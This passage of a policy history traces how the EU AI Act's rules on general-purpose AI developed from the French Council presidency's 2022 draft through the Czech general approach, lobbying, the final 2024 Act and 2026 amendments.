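The French text drew criticism from both sides. According to a notice for an event held by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, supporters thought the text was the only way to minimize the risk from future high-risk applications, while opponents thought it would cover many systems that nobody intended for high-risk use. Williams collected three fuller reactions, all of which can be checked against the draft.

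Edwards called the proposal "a big improvement" on Slovenia's but thought that its protection for trade secrets could "pretty much render" the duty to inform customers "non-existent". This worry is fair because Article 4b(5) does not specify who decides when a secret outweighs a customer's need to know. The provider therefore decides first, and a small customer is unlikely to take it to court, so customers would get less information than they needed. But the protection applies only to that paragraph. The provider would still have to supply instructions on the system's accuracy and limitations, and show its technical documentation to the authorities.

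Edwards also objected to the absence of Article 14, on human oversight. Edwards said the makers of general-purpose systems would find human oversight very hard to guarantee, but their customers could do little about it alone. Edwards gave the example of a user who needs to "pull the plug" on a system that produces unfair results. Stopping the system is probably the easier half of the problem, because the firm that builds the CV tool can add a button that lets a recruiter overrule or switch off the ranking. But the firm may not be able to help the recruiter understand why the model ranked an applicant last without help from the model's maker. The edit of 15 June made this existing problem worse by removing the maker's duty to describe any aids to interpretation.

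Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, also welcomed the move away from a full exemption. But he wanted general-purpose systems to meet every requirement in the Act, and criticised the French text for applying only some of them, allowing self-assessment and exempting smaller firms.

The complaint about self-assessment is the weakest of these. Self-assessment ("internal control") was already the general rule for the high-risk systems in Annex III, so the firm that makes the CV tool would assess itself too. The main exception was remote biometric identification, where the Commission wanted an outside body involved in the assessment. A general-purpose image recognition system that could identify people at a distance would have avoided that check under Article 4b, although a company that turned it into a biometric product would still have needed it.

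Benifei's criticism of the missing requirements was stronger. Article 55a(3) had already exempted small and medium-sized companies from all the duties, so the concessions on quality management and incident reporting could benefit only companies above the EU's size limit for that group. This weakens the usual argument for lighter duties, that small companies cannot afford the full set. Some of the companies that benefited might have only a few hundred staff, but they also include Google and Microsoft, which could easily bear the cost. Leaving out record-keeping is easier to justify, since the CV tool can log its own inputs and results.

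Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, director general of the trade association DigitalEurope, objected that the text could expand the Act's scope "quite dramatically". She argued that most deployers would not use general-purpose AI for high-risk purposes, and questioned why they should have to meet all these requirements.

Article 4b of the French text places its duties on the provider of a general-purpose system, so a company that only uses the system to write marketing copy would owe nothing under it. The case against these duties is stronger for providers, because their obligations would depend on what customers might do. Even a provider with almost no high-risk customers would have to comply in full or use Article 4c, which exempts providers that exclude high-risk uses in good faith. That exemption is a reasonable answer for a provider that does not want high-risk customers, but one that sells to everybody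 and cannot honestly rule out misuse would have to pay for full compliance.

Bonefeld-Dahl said that some estimates put that cost at €100,000 to €300,000 for a single AI product, and that the Commission's own figures were too low because they assumed average IT salaries rather than those of compliance officers. Even €300,000 is small compared with the more than $1 billion that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. A provider would also pay once for a model that many customers share, whereas without Article 4b each high-risk customer would have to investigate the same model separately and with less information. But the estimates are for one product, and a general-purpose provider's costs could well be higher because it would have to consider every high-risk use its system might have.

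## What did the Czech presidency keep, and what reached the final law?

The Czech presidency started work before France's term ended. On 17 June 2022, the day the Telecom Working Party discussed France's consolidated text, national officials received the Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), written by the incoming Czech chair. The Czechs based it on the French progress report and told governments to work from the French consolidated text. They wanted a general approach by the telecoms ministers' meeting in December.

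The paper put four matters to the member states: the definition of AI, the classification of high-risk systems, governance, and the exclusion of national security. On each, governments could choose to keep the French text unchanged. All four came from the open issues in France's report, but the paper left out the overlap with other EU laws and most of the dispute over policing. It also left out general-purpose AI, on which the French articles were only a month old.

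Governments gave their preferences on 5 July. According to the Council of the European Union, the Czech presidency wrote the most widely supported option on each question into a second compromise text, which it presented on 20 July. A third text followed in two parts in September and a fourth on 19 October.

### The four questions

The definition of an AI system changed the most. The Czechs gave governments the options of keeping the existing wording, returning to the Commission's, or narrowing the Act to systems built with machine learning, with or without "knowledge-based approaches", which reason from facts and rules that human experts have usually encoded. Governments settled on machine learning plus logic- and knowledge-based approaches. They removed Annex I, the list of techniques, along with the Commission's power to amend it through delegated acts. The Commission could instead specify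 the technical details of the two approaches through implementing acts, which it adopts under the supervision of member-state representatives.

This narrowed the Act less than it seems, because a recital in the September draft counted logistic regression, Bayesian estimation and "search and optimisation methods" as machine learning. Much of what governments had disliked in Annex I therefore returned in the explanatory text. Another recital was more useful to makers of ordinary software because it excluded systems that only execute rules written by people.

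The Czechs replaced the French rule that everything described in Annex III was high-risk. One proposed filter would have had providers assess their own systems against general criteria. The other would have classified systems by their output. Those making fully automated decisions would always be high-risk, while those providing information to a human decision-maker would be high-risk only if that information could lead to a significant risk. The general approach developed this second idea and exempted systems whose output is "purely accessory" to the decision. A tool that ranks job applicants would be unlikely to qualify for the exemption, but one that only puts their CVs into a common format might.

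The Commission was to explain "purely accessory" in implementing acts. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, objected that companies would have no certainty for their investments while they waited for these acts. The complaint was fair, since a company needs to know whether a product is high-risk before building it. The filter reached the final Act in a different form, with a list of conditions in Article 6(3).

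France's wording survived best on governance. The general approach kept an AI Board chaired by a member state, with the Commission attending but not voting. It dropped the eight outside experts France had wanted on the Board and added a permanent subgroup for stakeholders instead. The Czechs also gave the Board more work supporting national authorities. Their October draft, recorded by the Council of the European Union, required the Commission to create a central pool of experts if the Board asked for one. Governments did not adopt the most centralising option, which would have let the Commission investigate high-risk systems itself in exceptional circumstances.

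The national security exclusion became broader under the Czech presidency. The French consolidated text had excluded systems developed or used "exclusively" for military or national security purposes. The Czechs warned that deleting "exclusively" could make it unclear which systems were excluded, but the general approach deleted it, added defence purposes, and applied the exclusion regardless of who carried out the activity. The Act could therefore apply to a system sold to a city police force but not to the same system sold to an intelligence service. In 2023 the Parliament rejected this wording, and the final Act restored "exclusively".

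Most of France's other provisions for the police stayed in the text, and the Czechs extended some of them. France had cut the detail in public database entries on police and migration systems, and the October draft exempted such systems from registration. The September draft let the police test systems in the real world without the subjects' informed consent. France's urgency procedure, which let the police use an unassessed system before asking permission, was still in the text that the EU Council prepared in November 2023 for the last round of talks with the Parliament. The final Act includes it too, but unlike the French draft, it requires the police to discard the results if the authority refuses permission.

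### General-purpose AI in the December text

The Czech presidency kept the separate title on general-purpose AI and most of the wording of Articles 4a to 4c. Its main change, in the draft of 23 September, was to Article 4b(1). France's text had applied certain high-risk requirements directly, but under the Czech version they would bind providers only once the Commission had adopted an implementing act specifying how they should apply.

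| | French text, June 2022 | General approach, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and security, most user instructions | The whole chapter of high-risk requirements, as adapted by the Commission |
| When they start | With the rest of the Act | When the implementing act applies; the Commission has 18 months to adopt it |
| Information for customers | What they need to comply, subject to trade secrets | The same, but the Commission may specify what providers must share |
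| Provider rules out all high-risk uses in good faith | Exempt, but must act on "statistically significant trends" of misuse | Exempt, but must take proportionate measures against any misuse it learns of |
| Small or medium-sized provider | Exempt | Exempt, with a rule to stop larger companies using it as a front |

On paper, this was stricter than the French text because the whole chapter includes record-keeping and human oversight, which France had left out, to the annoyance of Edwards and Benifei. But the Commission could adapt every requirement in light of "technical feasibility" and the market, so nobody could say in December 2022 what a provider would have to do. If the Commission missed its deadline, the provider would not have to meet the requirements until the Commission acted. The duty to help customers did not depend on the implementing act, so the software firm with the CV tool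 could at least have asked for information.

The delay addressed a real fault in the French draft, which left unclear how rules written for single-purpose products applied to a language model. *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), the Council of the EU's press release on the agreement, said the Commission would first hold a consultation and carry out a "detailed impact assessment", but Article 4b(1) requires neither.

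The Czech presidency kept the two exemptions, but makers that excluded all high-risk uses could no longer wait for a statistical trend before acting on misuse.

Ambassadors approved the whole text on 18 November. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* described this as the Council's adoption, but ministers still had to vote. Table.Media's *AI Act still about details* (2022) reported that Germany had agreed while hoping for further adjustments, and Germany recorded its reservations in the Council of the EU's *Statement by Germany* (2022). Ministers adopted the general approach on 6 December, with "unanimous support" for its objectives and approach, according to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 December 2022* (2022). OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days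 earlier, too late to affect the text.

### What companies asked for

The companies that made general-purpose systems wanted Article 4b removed. On 27 September 2022 BSA, a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, joined other industry groups in a statement arguing that the duties should fall on the companies that put a system to a high-risk use. The groups said that placing the duties on the original developer would hurt open-source development and AI uptake in Europe. BusinessEurope made much the same case before the December vote, saying that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach".

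In February 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published an account of this effort, *The lobbying ghost in the machine*. It drew on meeting records and documents released by EU institutions, which are good evidence that Google and Microsoft pressed officials not to impose the duties on the makers of general-purpose systems. In a paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, which *Time* magazine later obtained, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

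It is harder to show that this lobbying changed the Council's text. The Czechs had put the implementing act into their draft four days before the BSA statement appeared, so the statement cannot have prompted it, though companies had been making the argument privately for months. The companies also did not get what they asked for, since Article 4b survived. A delay suited them, but it also suited governments that did not yet know how to regulate the technology. National governments disclose little about who meets their negotiators in Brussels, so the evidence on lobbying is thinnest for the Council, where it would matter most for this question.

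### France and Cédric O in 2023

The Parliament's position, adopted on 14 June 2023, covered "foundation models", large models that are trained on broad data and that others can adapt. Its Article 28b applied to these models even before anyone built them into a product. It set out the duties in the law itself instead of leaving them to the Commission, as the Council had.

France resisted this in the negotiations that followed. In November 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models. Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish technical information about their models, and would face no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the risks lay in how people used AI, so the law should regulate uses rather than the underlying technology. France also wanted to protect Mistral AI, which was founded in Paris that spring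 and was one of the few European firms trying to compete with OpenAI. The government feared that heavy obligations would most hurt companies still catching up.

In eighteen months, France had gone from drafting binding duties for general-purpose AI to opposing them. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because in 2022 France was drafting as chair of the Council rather than for itself. The government also had no company like Mistral to consider then.

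O had a stake in Mistral through his consultancy and advised the company. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives warned that the Parliament's text would endanger Europe's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty". In September the French government appointed O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, to its advisory committee on generative AI. Critics, including Corporate Europe Observatory, saw O as a former minister using the contacts he had made in office to weaken a law that would bind his own company. Thierry Breton, the French commissioner in charge of the Act, said that Mistral was defending its business rather than the general interest.

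O argued that Europe would lose the technology altogether if it regulated companies before they could grow. As a minister, well before Mistral existed, he had worried about Europe's gap with the United States and China, so his financial interest cannot fully explain his position. But in 2022 he had called the Commission's proposal "balanced", and by 2023 he stood to gain from lighter rules.

France's ethics authority, the HATVP, allowed O to set up the consultancy in 2022 on condition that for three years he did not lobby former colleagues still in government or the departments that had worked for him. Later that year it objected to him joining the board of Atos, a French IT company. The consultancy conditions still allowed O to sign open letters and lobby the Parliament in Brussels. Critics complained more about his influence than about broken rules, so the conditions do not settle their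 complaint.

### The rules in the 2024 Act

Spain held the presidency in the second half of 2023 and had to combine the Council's Article 4b with the Parliament's Article 28b. Its compromise of 28 November, set out by the Council of the European Union, applied to models, as the Parliament's text did, and used the Council's term "general-purpose" to describe them. It added a stricter tier for models with "systemic risk" and codes of practice that companies could use to show compliance.

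The Spanish draft also kept a remnant of the French scheme, the core of Article 4b, into the final days of the negotiations. If people could use a general-purpose system directly in at least one high-risk scenario, its provider would have to name the high-risk uses it was suitable for and meet the requirements as the Commission adapted them. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, and the Act that the European Union (2024) published in July 2024 does not include that duty.

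The final Act gives every provider of a general-purpose AI model four main duties. The provider must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. The definition of a general-purpose model is now based on what the model can do and no longer on what its provider intends.

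The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities of the systemic-risk tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The Spanish draft had set the threshold ten times higher. GPT-3, the model people had in mind in 2022, took about 3 × 10²³, far below either figure. Providers of models above the threshold must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

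The duty to inform customers is the clearest carry-over from 2022, and the final Act keeps it along with the protection for trade secrets. The Parliament's Article 28b contained a similar duty, so France cannot take sole credit. But the French text included the principle that a model's maker has obligations before any customer uses the model for a high-risk purpose a year before the Parliament voted on its version. Both texts also include technical documentation.

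The copyright rules and the focus on models came from the Parliament. The systemic-risk tier, the computing threshold, the codes of practice and the AI Office took shape in the final negotiations. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The codes are closer to what France wanted in 2023 than to anything it drafted in 2022, although the duties they cover are binding.

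The final Act drops France's exemption for small firms, but its exemption for open-source models partly serves the same purpose. France's definition had covered open-source software without exempting it. Negotiators were still adjusting the open-source exemption on 6 December 2023, in a *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). In the final Act, it frees providers of such models from the documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. Article 25 retains a small part of France's other exemption. Under that article, a provider that clearly rules out turning its AI system into a high-risk one does not have to give documentation to a company that does so anyway.

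For the CV tool, the result is between the Slovenian and French texts. The software firm can demand information about what the model can and cannot do, even from a small maker. Under the French draft, Article 10 would have required the maker to check its training data for biases that could lead to discrimination in recruitment. No rule now requires this, so the firm would have to look for the bias itself.

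### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026, did not postpone these duties. It removed the Commission's power to approve codes of practice by implementing act, but a provider can still rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate. It also extended the AI Office's exclusive control over products built on general-purpose models to cases where the model and the product come from different companies in the same group,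 with some exceptions for sectors that have their own supervisors. Providers of generative systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial.

In 2026 the European Union extended two ideas from the French drafts. France had wanted to exempt microenterprises from the quality management system requirement. The 2024 Act instead let them run a simplified system, and now all small and medium-sized firms can do so. France had also proposed allowing real-world testing outside sandboxes for the systems in Annex III, and the Union now also allows it for AI in regulated products.

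The high-risk rules have been delayed much longer because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for systems in Annex III will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. In 2022, France had asked for 36 months between the Act's entry into force and its application, and the systems in Annex III now get 40. Until December 2027, a firm that turns a new language model into a recruitment tool does not have to meet the high-risk requirements, although the model's maker already has duties under the Act.
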